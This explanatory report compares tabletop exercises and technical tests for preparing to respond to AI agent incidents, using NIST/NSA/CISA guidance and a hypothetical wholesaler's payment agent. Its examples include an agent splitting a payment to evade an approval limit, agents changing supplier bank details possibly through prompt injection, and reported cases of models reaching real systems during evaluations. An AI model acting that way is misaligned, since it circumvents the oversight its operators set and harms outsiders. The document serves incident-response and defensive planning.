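# What tabletop exercises and technical tests can each establish about responding to AI agent incidents

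## What are tabletop exercises, technical tests and AI agent incidents?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people say how they would respond to an emergency, without touching any systems. A technical test runs a system and measures what happens. Organisations have long used both to prepare for power cuts, data theft and server room fires. They now also have to prepare for incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that act on an organisation's behalf and sometimes do things nobody told them to do. The two methods provide different evidence about how prepared an organisation is. For example, a tabletop exercise can reveal in an hour that none of the managers knows who may switch an agent off, but it takes a technical test to find out whether the switch works.

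### Agents and control incidents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model can only take in text and produce more text. The harness, sometimes called "scaffolding", is the software that passes the model its inputs, carries out the actions it requests and limits what it can do. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to open a file or send an email, for example. The harness carries it out and includes the result in the model's next input. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in order.

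In a hypothetical example, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, matches each one to a purchase order and sends payment instructions to the bank. Invoices above $10,000 need approval from someone in finance, and the harness enforces this by blocking any single payment over that sum. One Friday an invoice for $24,000 arrives while the approver is away, and the agent pays it in three instalments of $8,000. The supplier is genuine, the total is correct and nobody has broken into any system.

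The usual definition of a cyber incident fits this case awkwardly. The reference guidance in the United States is SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It adopts a statutory definition, under which an incident is an occurrence that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates (or imminently threatens to violate) the law or the organisation's security and acceptable-use policies. All seven of its examples involve an attacker, such as someone who deploys ransomware or uses phishing emails to take over accounts and commit fraud. The wholesaler could classify its split invoice as a policy violation, but it would have no intruder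 to expel.

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which calls this other kind of event a control incident. In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A control incident can occur in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect any outsider. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

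The agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers, which happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. But a control incident can also fall entirely outside computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

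NIST staff had made a similar distinction at a workshop in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates incidents in which AI is the object, such as the theft of a model, from those in which it is the subject. The second category is much broader than the October definition because it includes criminals who misuse a model and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. Unlike the second category, the October definition does not require harm, so the wholesaler's payments can count as a control incident even though everyone received the right amount.

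Whether they count depends on the meaning of "significant", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a correct payment to a real supplier is significant. "Near-miss" is just as hard to define. If a clerk had noticed three draft payments and cancelled them, most people would probably call that a near-miss, yet the agent would already have broken the rule. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

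"Uninstructed" has drawn criticism too. Suppose the invoice had contained hidden text telling the agent to split the payment. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection, and the agencies class the resulting actions as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* phrases the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. In TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot and complains that the guidance is written for laboratories and overlooks the outsiders their agents reach. Mitiga has a stake in this, but the first complaint matters in practice. When three odd payments turn up in the ledger, responders won't know whether a planted instruction caused them until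 they investigate, so the plan for the first hour must cover both cases.

The October document uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", and its full term is "SI control incident". It does so because an executive order tells federal agencies to use the new term in place of artificial intelligence in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. (A Russian technology site's report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), gives the order's number as 14434.) The document defines an "SI agent" as a generative model with software that gives it tools. The definition doesn't require superhuman ability, so the wholesaler's payment agent would fit. However, the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with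 little supervision, and add only that the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents.

### From preparation to reporting

Nelson and colleagues describe incident response through six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect prepare an organization by setting policy, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. The 2012 edition of the same guidance described a cycle from preparation to a review after the incident, which suited a time when incidents were rare and most were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and in the current version organizations feed back lessons from every function as soon as they learn them.

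The October guidance groups its ten voluntary practices into five stages. It combines the groundwork into one stage, Prepare, keeps Detect, Respond and Recover, and adds Report, which Nelson and colleagues treat as part of those three.

For the wholesaler, preparing means deciding which accounts and files the agent may access, building a way to halt it, naming the people who may do so, and rehearsing. Detection begins with an event, such as three equal payments to one supplier within a minute. Someone then has to investigate before calling the event an incident.

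In the response stage, incident handlers confirm what has happened, collect evidence, decide what to do first, limit the damage and look for the root cause. Limiting the damage, called containment, involves halting agents, revoking their credentials (the passwords and keys that give them access) and cutting their network connections. Handlers cannot always do this on their own authority. Nelson and colleagues note that the decision to shut down a critical service may rest with the organisation's leadership. They also give roles to lawyers, press officers, the owners of the affected systems and outside contractors. At the wholesaler, the bank and the agent's supplier would also have roles.

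Recovery restores what the incident damaged. If an agent was involved, operators also have to decide when it may run again. They should first check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, according to the summary of the October guidance in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Reporting means informing the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public. Some reporting is required by law, but telling NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses is voluntary.

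How well this sequence suits agents is an open question. In its report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended, NIST warns that life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI (quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). Participants feared that agent failures would unfold faster than people could react. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports two more of their concerns: isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services, and an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. These are practitioners' judgements, not measurements, but tests could check each of them.

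### Exercises and tests

The US federal doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), divides emergency exercises into two groups by how much of a response people actually carry out. Discussion-based exercises focus mostly on strategy and policy. Operations-based exercises include a real-time response, in which people start making calls or moving equipment. Four of the doctrine's exercise types show the range.

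| Type | What people do | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans, authorities and procedures, with little interaction | Finance and IT staff hear what the payment agent may do and who is responsible for it |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario and the problems that a facilitator puts to them | They say what they would do on finding the three instalments |
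| Functional exercise | Carry out their response tasks in real time, usually with simulated movement of resources | They search a copy of the logs and telephone a colleague who plays the bank |
| Full-scale exercise | Mobilise real people and resources, often across several organisations | The wholesaler, its bank and the agent's supplier respond together |

The doctrine also lists workshops, which produce a document such as a procedure or an agreement, and games, in which teams make decisions under rules and see the consequences. Its remaining type, the drill, is an operations-based exercise that checks a single function against an established standard. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes the most realistic exercises, in which staff deploy to the scene and act as if a real incident had occurred.

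Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) put the usual length of a tabletop exercise at two to eight hours in an older NIST guide, SP 800-84, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*. A facilitator presents the scenario and asks questions, a data collector takes notes, and a debrief informs a written report that recommends changes to the plan. Functional exercises last from several hours to several days and rely on injects, pieces of new information that the organisers release as the scenario unfolds. One sample inject in the guide is a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. Facilitators also use injects in tabletop exercises.

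Grance and colleagues distinguish tests from exercises. They use "exercise" for examining a plan and the people in it, and "test" for examining a system with quantifiable measures, in conditions as close to daily operation as possible. Their examples of tests are cutting the power to a machine and timing whether a chain of emergency phone calls finishes within its limit. However, a large test can also have a scenario and injects. They say the main difference is then the setting, since a test takes place in the operational environment whenever possible. What Homeland Security calls a drill could also count as a test under NIST's definition. Grance and colleagues acknowledge that usage varies and that their definitions are not meant to be definitive.

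The 2006 guide says test results should be as repeatable as is reasonable, and a backup generator mostly meets that standard. The guide could not anticipate a component that chooses its own next step, as an AI agent does. An agent given the same invoice twice may handle it differently, so a single run, good or bad, is weak evidence about the next one.

### Technical methods for agents

Four kinds of technical test apply to agents. Some need a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

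*Playback* feeds a recorded trajectory through monitors or controls without running the model again. At the wholesaler, it could show whether a new alarm would have gone off at the second instalment.

A *re-run* runs the model again, from the start or from a saved step, in a rebuilt environment. It can show whether the agent splits the invoice again and, if repeated enough times, how often.

A *red-team run* is a controlled run designed to provoke harmful or out-of-scope behaviour, or to attack a safeguard. Testers might give the agent a large invoice, an absent approver and a supplier who threatens to stop deliveries.

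A *stop drill*, sometimes called a stand-down drill, is a live test of whether agents halt when ordered to and lose their access. Like any drill, it needs a standard to measure against, such as no payment going out more than sixty seconds after the order.

### What it means to settle a question

A discussion or a test settles a question when the answer would change a plan and someone could later show that answer to be right or wrong. The question "Who can halt the payment agent on a Saturday?" meets both conditions. The plan would name that person, and a phone call one Saturday may reveal that they have no login. "Does revoking the agent's bank credential stop payments that are already in the queue?" also meets them. If revoking the credential does not stop those payments, the plan needs a phone number for the bank's night desk.

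"Are we ready for a rogue agent?" is too vague to test, since almost any outcome is compatible with a yes. If the finance director would revoke the agent's credentials whether or not it in some sense meant to get round the $10,000 limit, the wholesaler's plan doesn't depend on the agent's intent. Intent may still be a good research question, and researchers may one day answer it.

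## Which questions can discussion settle, and which need a test?

Discussion can settle questions that the participants have the authority to decide, such as who may stop the agent, whom to notify and which loss to accept. Questions about how a model, harness, credential or log behaves need a test, and questions about how fast and how well people act need a functional exercise. Other questions can be answered just by reading a contract or configuration file.

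### Decisions, behaviour and records

Discussion can settle decisions because announcing a decision can be enough to make it. If the wholesaler's finance director tells a meeting that the night supervisor may halt the payment agent, the supervisor has that authority from then on. An engineer at the same meeting might say that the halt command works within a minute. The engineer may well be right, but saying so doesn't change how the command works, and the others have learned only what the engineer believes.

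Discussion can settle a decision only if the person who owns it is present. If the finance director sends a deputy, the participants can only guess what the director would say. The wholesaler's managers also can't settle by discussion whether the bank will reverse a payment at three in the morning.

Some practitioners already separate discussion from testing. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, describes AI red-teaming as a time-bound evaluation of the risks AI systems pose. Its tabletop exercise is a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system. Participants can practise making decisions this way, but they cannot learn how their own system behaves.

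Some guidance doesn't separate what discussion can settle from what needs a test. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley passes on advice from CYGNVS, which sells an incident response platform, to judge tabletop exercises by metrics such as response time and proper escalation paths. A tabletop can check an escalation path, since the organisation decides what the path is, but measuring response time needs a test. In a discussion, someone can say "we'd phone the bank" in two seconds, without having to find the number or wait on hold.

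Discussion is weak evidence about systems because everyone in a room can share the same mistake. This happened in 2026 to companies that test AI models. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an evaluation that Irregular ran for OpenAI in a supposedly isolated environment that could reach the public internet. The model attacked a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. TechRadar's contributor attributes the open connection in Anthropic's tests to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. Participants in a tabletop exercise the week before would probably have taken the isolation for granted, so the discussion would have helped only if it had led someone to check.

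No company can test everything, and an engineer's word is often good enough, particularly if the engineer tried the command last week and is reporting the result. The plan should still list untested statements as assumptions, each with a name and a date, so that later readers don't mistake them for findings.

Tests can measure how a response performs, but not whether that performance is good enough. For example, a stop drill might show that the last payment left 95 seconds after the order to halt. Someone has to decide how long a delay is acceptable, preferably before seeing the result.

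Reading a record takes less work than a tabletop exercise or a technical test, yet people often skip it. A&O Shearman's *Why Knowing Your Technology Matters Before A Cyber-attack* (2026) reports that, in the experience of the recovery firm Fenix24, even well-run organisations tend to estimate how many devices they own. When Fenix24 maps an organisation's systems during a recovery, it is not uncommon to find equipment that nobody knew existed or that should have been retired years earlier. This is a law firm relaying the impressions of a company it works with, so it gives no rate. Still, if managers have to estimate how many devices they own, it seems unwise to rely on their memory of what an agent's account is allowed to do.

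Some questions about the past can be answered only from a record. SC Media's columnist imagines an evaluator that discovers, three months after a test, that its harness was misconfigured. The customer wants to know whether its runs used the faulty version. A new test would measure only the current harness, and the staff who ran the old test may not remember. The columnist therefore asks evaluators to keep a dated record of every run, including the harness version, the network policy actually in force, and the configuration of the model and its safeguards. A contract clause promising that "the environment is isolated" is no substitute, because the record is needed if that promise turns out to be false.

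Reading also has limits, because it shows what a setting is but not always what it does. A self-assessment from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, includes the question "What is the privilege boundary for your agents, and does it actually constrain them?" The wholesaler could answer the first half by opening a file, but to answer the second it would have to run an agent in a sandbox and have it attempt something outside the boundary.

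### Forty payment agents at ten past two

Suppose the wholesaler has grown and now runs 40 instances of its payment agent, which together make 20 payments a minute. At 02:10, when the office is empty and one person is on call, one instance starts changing suppliers' bank account numbers, first a packaging firm's and then a haulier's. The next payments to both go to the new accounts. A fraudster may have planted the new numbers in a forged invoice, or the agent may have misread a footer.

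The wholesaler could ask these twelve questions before such a night.

| Question | What settles it | Why the other methods fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order all 40 instances to stop? | Discussion, with the finance director present | The permission list shows who is able to stop them, which is not the same as who should |
| Is it worse to pay honest suppliers late, or to keep paying while some money goes astray? | Discussion | A test can help to price both outcomes, but managers still have to choose |
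| Whom should the person on call ring first: the bank, the suppliers or the agent's vendor? | Discussion | An exercise can show how long each takes to answer, but not whose help matters most |
| Must the vendor hand over its logs, and how soon? | Reading the contract | Managers may remember the terms they asked for, and a vendor that helps in an exercise may have no duty to help later |
| Can the agent's account change bank details without approval? | Reading the configuration | People describe the permissions they meant to grant |
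| Do the 40 instances share one bank credential? | Reading the configuration | Revoking a credential to see what stops would interrupt real payments |
| How long does the company keep the harness's logs? | Reading the configuration | A test would have to wait for the logs to expire |
| Would the monitor raise an alarm at the first changed account? | Playback of a trajectory | The settings list the monitor's rules, but not whether the agent's actions will match them |
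| Once halted, can an instance still reach the bank? | A stop drill | The manual describes the intended effect, and so does anyone who has read it |
| Given the same invoice, would the other 39 instances do the same? | Repeated re-runs in a sandbox | Identical settings don't guarantee identical actions, so neither an engineer nor the configuration can supply a rate |
| How soon would the person on call wake up, log in and give the order? | An unannounced functional exercise | People in a meeting are already awake, and the clock in a stop drill starts with the order |
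| Can an analyst list every supplier whose details changed, using only the logs? | A functional exercise | The configuration shows that logs exist, but not that anyone can find their way around them |

Finance can settle a related question in a meeting, which is whether the agent should ever change a supplier's bank account number. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an account can have permission to use a tool even though the task doesn't authorise every use of it. The configuration may well let the agent edit supplier records because someone once wanted it to correct postcodes. If finance decides that the agent should never change account numbers, an engineer can remove that permission the same afternoon, which would do more good than rehearsing for its misuse.

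The choice between stopping one instance and stopping all 40 also depends on whether they share a bank credential. If they all do, revoking it stops every one of them, and the wholesaler's managers can't choose to stop only one. Someone should check this before the managers meet. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations which fail to grasp the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more of a system than they need to. If the instances can be stopped separately, the managers could usefully spend half an hour discussing how much disruption they would accept to avoid suspending too much or too little.

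Responders also need to consider the damage that stopping an agent can do. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) draws on his work leading the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents. He says that customers improvise containment during an incident, and that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on its output, in which case the containment does more damage than the attacker did. His slides give no figures, and his employer sells cloud services, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, an agent instance that stops halfway through a batch may leave 30 invoices marked as paid when the bank has received instructions for only 12.

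Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each AI component. It should state what the component does for the business, what the containment options are, what each would cost and who has the authority to accept that cost. Only managers can grant that authority, and they should do so in a meeting with engineers and business owners, as Saul suggests. Testing can establish part of the cost. For example, engineers can halt an instance mid-batch in a sandbox and count the invoices affected before the meeting, so that managers have a measured figure to discuss.

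### Questions that divide

Some of the most natural questions fit no single method, because each contains a decision and a measurement.

"Would we notice?" needs both discussion and testing. Suppliers change banks for legitimate reasons, so finance has to decide which changes should raise an alarm at night. It might choose any changed account, a changed account followed by a payment, or five changes within an hour. Playback can then show whether the monitor raises that alarm, and an exercise can show whether anybody responds to it. Both checks matter because the monitor might raise the alarm correctly but send it to someone who has left the company.

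An organisation's confidence that it would notice an incident deserves little weight on its own. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, describes two critical infrastructure organisations that asked CISA to attack them. At one, the red team breached several workstations, raised its privileges across the network and moved on to other systems, and the security operations centre never flagged it. At the other, the centre caught and isolated the first attempt. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often attacks go unnoticed, and the attackers were people, not AI agents. Still, both organisations had a team whose job was to notice attacks, and a discussion beforehand might not have revealed which team would do so.

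The agent incidents suggest the same. Of the organisations that Anthropic's models had reached and that Anthropic was able to contact, two hadn't detected the activity until the company told them, according to SC Media. Developers can miss incidents too. TechRadar reports that, by Anthropic's own account, a fabricated tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days. TechRadar adds that many companies keep logs for only 90 days. An organisation that learns of an incident late may therefore find that the relevant logs have been deleted, so it is worth checking the retention setting now.

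The question "Is it safe to restart?" also has a part for discussion and a part that needs testing. Tests are needed to establish whether all the controls work and whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Checking the latter requires replaying the incident's trajectory, although a pass shows only that the controls would catch that particular sequence. TechRadar's contributor wants companies that buy agents to run this replay themselves and to treat a vendor's assurance that the model is fixed as only a first step.

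No result of this kind amounts to "safe", because some risk always remains. Someone has to accept that risk, and someone has to choose what to restore first. A&O Shearman's *The Decisions That Matter Before, During, And After A Cyber-attack* (2026) calls the order of recovery a commercial judgement, in which technology teams provide the information and business leaders decide. The wholesaler might restart five instances to pay suppliers who will otherwise stop deliveries, and have clerks pay everyone else by hand for a week. Managers can sensibly debate that choice in a meeting if the information comes from a test. If the engineers have only said that they are fairly confident, the managers are accepting a risk without knowing how large it is.

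"Has it changed anything else?" is harder to answer, because an analyst who finds no further changes in the records has not shown that there were none. The SANS self-assessment similarly distinguishes between an organisation being able to prove that nobody tampered with its files and having found no evidence of tampering. The search is stronger evidence that nothing else changed if the agent could not write to the logs, which the wholesaler can check by reading the permissions and then testing them. The wholesaler also has to decide how much assurance it wants before telling suppliers that their details are correct.

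Asking the agent what it changed is closer to a discussion than to a test, although the list it gives may be accurate. TechRadar's contributor advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on the receiving system's own log. For the wholesaler, that means the accounting system's edit history and the bank's list of payments.

### Sorting the October practices

The ten practices in the October guidance involve all these kinds of question. The table below sorts their contents by the check each one implies. Some of this sorting is interpretation, especially for the last three.

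| Practice | What people decide or read | What someone has to try |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Which access the task needs; the intended response to each defined scenario | Red-teaming of the controls before use; a trial of the mechanism that blocks or terminates agents |
| 2. Readiness of staff | Incident criteria and severity scores; whether leaders accept the risk of starting | Drills and simulations |
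| 3. Monitoring | The boundary of each agent's task | Whether monitors pick up activity in the model, harness, host computer and network |
| 4. Validation of monitors | Which accounts can reach the monitors and their logs | Red-teaming of the monitors; an attempt to alter logs from an agent's account |
| 5. Evidence | How long to keep logs and copies of the environment | Whether an analyst can reconstruct a trajectory from them |
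| 6. Shutdown | Which events trigger it; which other agents are similar enough to pause | A stop drill that includes revoking credentials |
| 7. Restart | Which remaining risk to accept, and who signs for it | Checks of every containment layer; playback of the incident trajectory |
| 8. Affected parties | Contract terms on notice and cooperation | Whether a message reaches the right person |
| 9. Government | Legal reporting duties; which voluntary reports to make | Whether staff can assemble a report in time |
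| 10. The public | What to publish, and when | Little or nothing |

Two of the steps within these practices are easy to confuse. Step 1.9 is to red-team control measures, using both people and AI systems, before deploying them, and Step 2.2 is to run drills and simulations. NIST, NSA and CISA cite ID.IM-02 for both, an entry in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework that covers lessons from security tests and exercises. A company that tracks its compliance by framework entry could therefore hold an exercise and mark ID.IM-02 as complete without red-teaming any of its controls.

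It is also unclear whether a tabletop exercise would satisfy step 2.2. A discussion doesn't qualify as a drill under federal exercise doctrine, but "simulation" is looser and could cover almost anything with a scenario. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures. The safest reading is that a tabletop can contribute to step 2.2 but can't complete it, because the step covers detection and recovery, which both depend on whether equipment works.

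The wording could matter in court. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices, although voluntary, to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. They also expect the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents parties must disclose in lawsuits. Courts have had little time to confirm this prediction. If the lawyers are right, an insurer that asks whether a company has "tested" its shutdown procedure may want more evidence than the minutes of a meeting.

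The agencies also limit testing by permitting AI systems to act as the red team only where their out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems" (Step 1.9). The wholesaler, for example, shouldn't let an agent attack the controls on its live payments. It can build a copy and attack that, but the live system may differ in some setting that nobody thought to reproduce. Discussion can't remove that uncertainty, but managers can decide whether to accept it. The agencies list red-teaming for critical systems among their areas for future work.

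Restarting raises a further problem for companies that train models. According to National Law Review's summary, the October guidance calls for recovery procedures that, after an incident during training, neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. A research team can choose a procedure in a meeting, but to find out whether it meets those two conditions, the team would have to measure the model's behaviour afterwards.

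The wholesaler doesn't train models, which affects whether some of the practices call for discussion or a test. gHale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the agencies wrote with developers in mind, especially those working with agents that are not yet on the market or that run with reduced safeguards. Practice 5 asks developers to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer can test whether it can do this, but the wholesaler has no weights, so its managers would instead ask whether the contract obliges the vendor to keep them. Vendors may also control the technical records and the means of repair, which is why workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notification clauses and commitments on evidence, ExecutiveGov reports.

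In other places the wholesaler has to go beyond the guidance. The monitoring step covers four layers (model, harness, host and network), but TechRadar's contributor objects that it omits identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He also notes that the shutdown practice covers only credentials under the developer's own control. If the vendor halts the misbehaving instance at 02:30, the access the wholesaler gave it to the accounting system may remain valid. The wholesaler would have to revoke that access itself, and should test doing so before an incident.

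## What does a tabletop exercise do well for agent incidents?

A tabletop exercise gets people to make decisions they have been putting off, in front of the colleagues who would have to carry them out. The wholesaler's finance director could decide at any time whether the night supervisor is allowed to halt all 40 payment agents, but might not do so until someone describes an incident at night and asks for an answer. An exercise also brings together people from different organisations, and it can cover events too large or dangerous to stage. These benefits don't show that participants will respond better in a real incident.

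### How a session runs

The organisers first set objectives, which work best as decisions the group must reach. "Agree who may halt the payment agents outside office hours" is a usable objective because everyone can see at the end whether the group has named someone. "Raise awareness of AI risk" is not usable because almost any meeting about AI would achieve it.

A facilitator runs the session and a note-taker records it. The players usually play themselves, so the finance director answers as finance director. The wholesaler would need whoever owns each decision named in the objectives, an engineer who knows the harness, and someone who deals with suppliers. Ideally, the bank and the agent's vendor would each send someone. If they don't, the facilitator can answer for them, as long as the note-taker marks those answers as invented.

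The organisers then write the scenario, a short account of what has happened so far. They can adapt an existing situation manual, the document that players read at the table. CISA (2024) publishes one for electricity companies, with blanks for the organisation's name and the exercise date. For an agent incident, a company has to add its own facts, such as which accounts the agent can use, what the harness records and what happens to a half-finished batch of payments. An engineer should look these up beforehand, or the players may spend the first half hour arguing about them.

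Once play starts, the facilitator releases injects one at a time and asks each person what they would do. The note-taker writes down every decision, who made it, what that person knew at the time and who disagreed. Factual questions, such as whether the bank's night desk accepts instructions by telephone, go on a separate list for someone to check afterwards.

The debrief should follow straight away, while people still remember where they hesitated. Participants go through their decisions, say what information they lacked and agree on what to change. Each change needs an owner and a date. "Improve out-of-hours cover" will probably still not be done a year later, so a better entry is "By 30 November the IT manager gives the night supervisor a login and watches her use it", which is harder to ignore and includes a trial of the new login.

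### Three injects for a payment agent

A useful inject makes participants choose between defensible options. Suppose the wholesaler bases its exercise on the ten-past-two scenario, in which one of its 40 payment agents starts changing suppliers' bank account numbers.

*02:25. The agent has now changed eleven suppliers' details and is still working. The engineer on call can halt it at once, but the harness saves a trajectory only when a run finishes normally, so halting the agent would destroy the record. Copying the record first would take ten minutes.*

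The players have to choose between stopping the agent and keeping the evidence. Money is going to the wrong place and the agent may do something worse, but the players also have a reason to wait, because the trajectory is the best evidence of the cause. If a fraudster's forged invoice misled the agent, the bank's fraud team needs to know and the fraudster may try again. If the agent misread a footer, the other 39 agents may misread it too.

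*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from In-Q-Tel, lists nine topics that an organisation's AI incident policy should cover. The two that bear on this choice are "surveillance vs. interdiction", roughly whether to watch the system or step in, and chain of custody, the record of who has handled the affected systems and data.

The 40 agents make 20 payments a minute, so they will make 200 while the engineer copies the record. They all read the same supplier list, so if the players halt only the agent that made the changes, the other 39 may still pay the changed accounts. Players who notice this will probably stop arguing about the one agent and ask how to block payments to the eleven suppliers.

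Someone may then propose revoking the bank credential but leaving the agent running while the engineer makes the copy. That might stop the payments and save the record, although the agent could keep editing supplier details unless it lost that access too. Nobody in the room can know whether the harness keeps running without its credentials, so the engineers need to test the idea in a sandbox. They might also change the harness to save each step as it happens, so that the next person on call wouldn't have to choose between stopping the payments and saving the record. Until then, the managers can at least set a rule, such as letting payments continue for no more than two minutes to save a record.

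Letting the agent run to gather evidence is harder to justify if it is acting on another company's systems. The wholesaler can choose to risk its own money for better evidence, but it would struggle to defend watching while the other company took the losses.

*03:10. The vendor's night engineer says that another customer has reported the same fault, and recommends halting every agent. He can't name the customer or share its logs before morning. Two hauliers have said that they won't load their lorries at 06:00 unless their money has arrived.*

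Now the players have to decide whether to stop 39 agents that have done nothing wrong so far, on the word of someone who can't show his evidence. When they ask for more information, the facilitator should refuse and point out that waiting until morning is also a choice, with a cost that the sales manager can estimate. If the finance director answers too easily, the facilitator can announce that the director's phone is off and ask the night supervisor instead. Somebody may suggest halting all the agents and paying the two hauliers by hand, and the players would then need to work out who can access the bank's website at that hour.

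*07:40. A packaging firm rings to ask where its money is. It mentions that one of its own customers has received a strange email from the agent's address. A trade journalist has left two messages.*

This inject forces participants to decide what to tell people before anyone knows the cause. The company's lawyer may want to say nothing yet, while the person who deals with suppliers may want to warn all of them to check their account details. Both positions are reasonable, and the two should have this argument during the exercise, before a real incident. Until now everyone has treated the incident as a payments problem, but after the email someone also has to decide whether to search for other outsiders the agent has contacted.

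The facilitator keeps the cause secret until the end of the session, because real responders wouldn't know it either. The facilitator can then reveal that the invoice was forged and ask which decisions the players would change, then ask which they would change if the agent had misread a footer instead. If they wouldn't change any in either case, their plan for the first few hours doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

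The three injects cover five and a half hours of an incident, and a group could discuss them in an afternoon. The facilitator can also jump ahead three weeks, to the day when an insurer asks for the logs, which isn't possible in an exercise that runs in real time.

### Exercises between organisations

A single company can settle its own decisions, but an incident may involve organisations whose staff have never met. CISA addressed this problem in the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from the water industry's security information group, dates the exercise to 13 June 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours on it at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, according to CISA's press release. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the partnership through which CISA plans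 with companies, led the exercise. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Defense.

The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. One participant, the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it in the same press release as simulating the compromise of a critical AI system. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that fifteen companies took part and that Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies observed. It also reports that the exercise had three modules, whose details CISA didn't release at the time. CISA later posted the scenario on its page for the exercises.

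That page, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, gives four main objectives:

- explore opportunities to share information about incidents involving AI-enabled systems
- examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages
- identify improvements to incident plans, information sharing and resilience
- assess what government, industry and foreign partners need in order to share information and work together

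These objectives are vaguer than the wholesaler's, and it would be hard to show that a group had failed to "explore" something. They may still have suited a first meeting. Clayton Romans, a JCDC official, told CyberScoop that part of the purpose was "establishing the lexicon" with companies new to the field. Discussion can produce a shared vocabulary, and fifteen companies that each mean something different by "incident" will have trouble reporting one. The discussion was less likely to go into depth, because if 50 people had shared the four hours equally, each would have spoken for less than five minutes.

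The second exercise had a more concrete purpose. CISA had begun drafting a playbook for cooperation on AI security incidents, and it used the exercise to test the draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure organisations that were building AI into their operations. It planned to include lessons from both exercises in the final version. A company could sensibly develop its own plan in the same order, using one session to gather material and another to let readers point out gaps in the draft, such as not saying whom to call.

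The exercises resulted in the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA (2025) released on 14 January 2025. It sets out voluntary processes for sharing information about AI security threats and incidents. This focus on information sharing matches the exercises' first objective.

In the June 2024 scenario the AI system was the target, and a company that has been attacked has good reasons to ask the government for help. After a control incident, the company may instead owe an apology or compensation to someone who doesn't yet know that anything has happened. This gives it more reason to delay reporting, so a plan that works for victims of an attack may not work here. An exercise on agent incidents should therefore include at least one inject in which reporting is against the company's interest. The strange email at 07:40 could be that inject if the facilitator adds that the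 recipient hasn't complained.

### An hour with a fictional system

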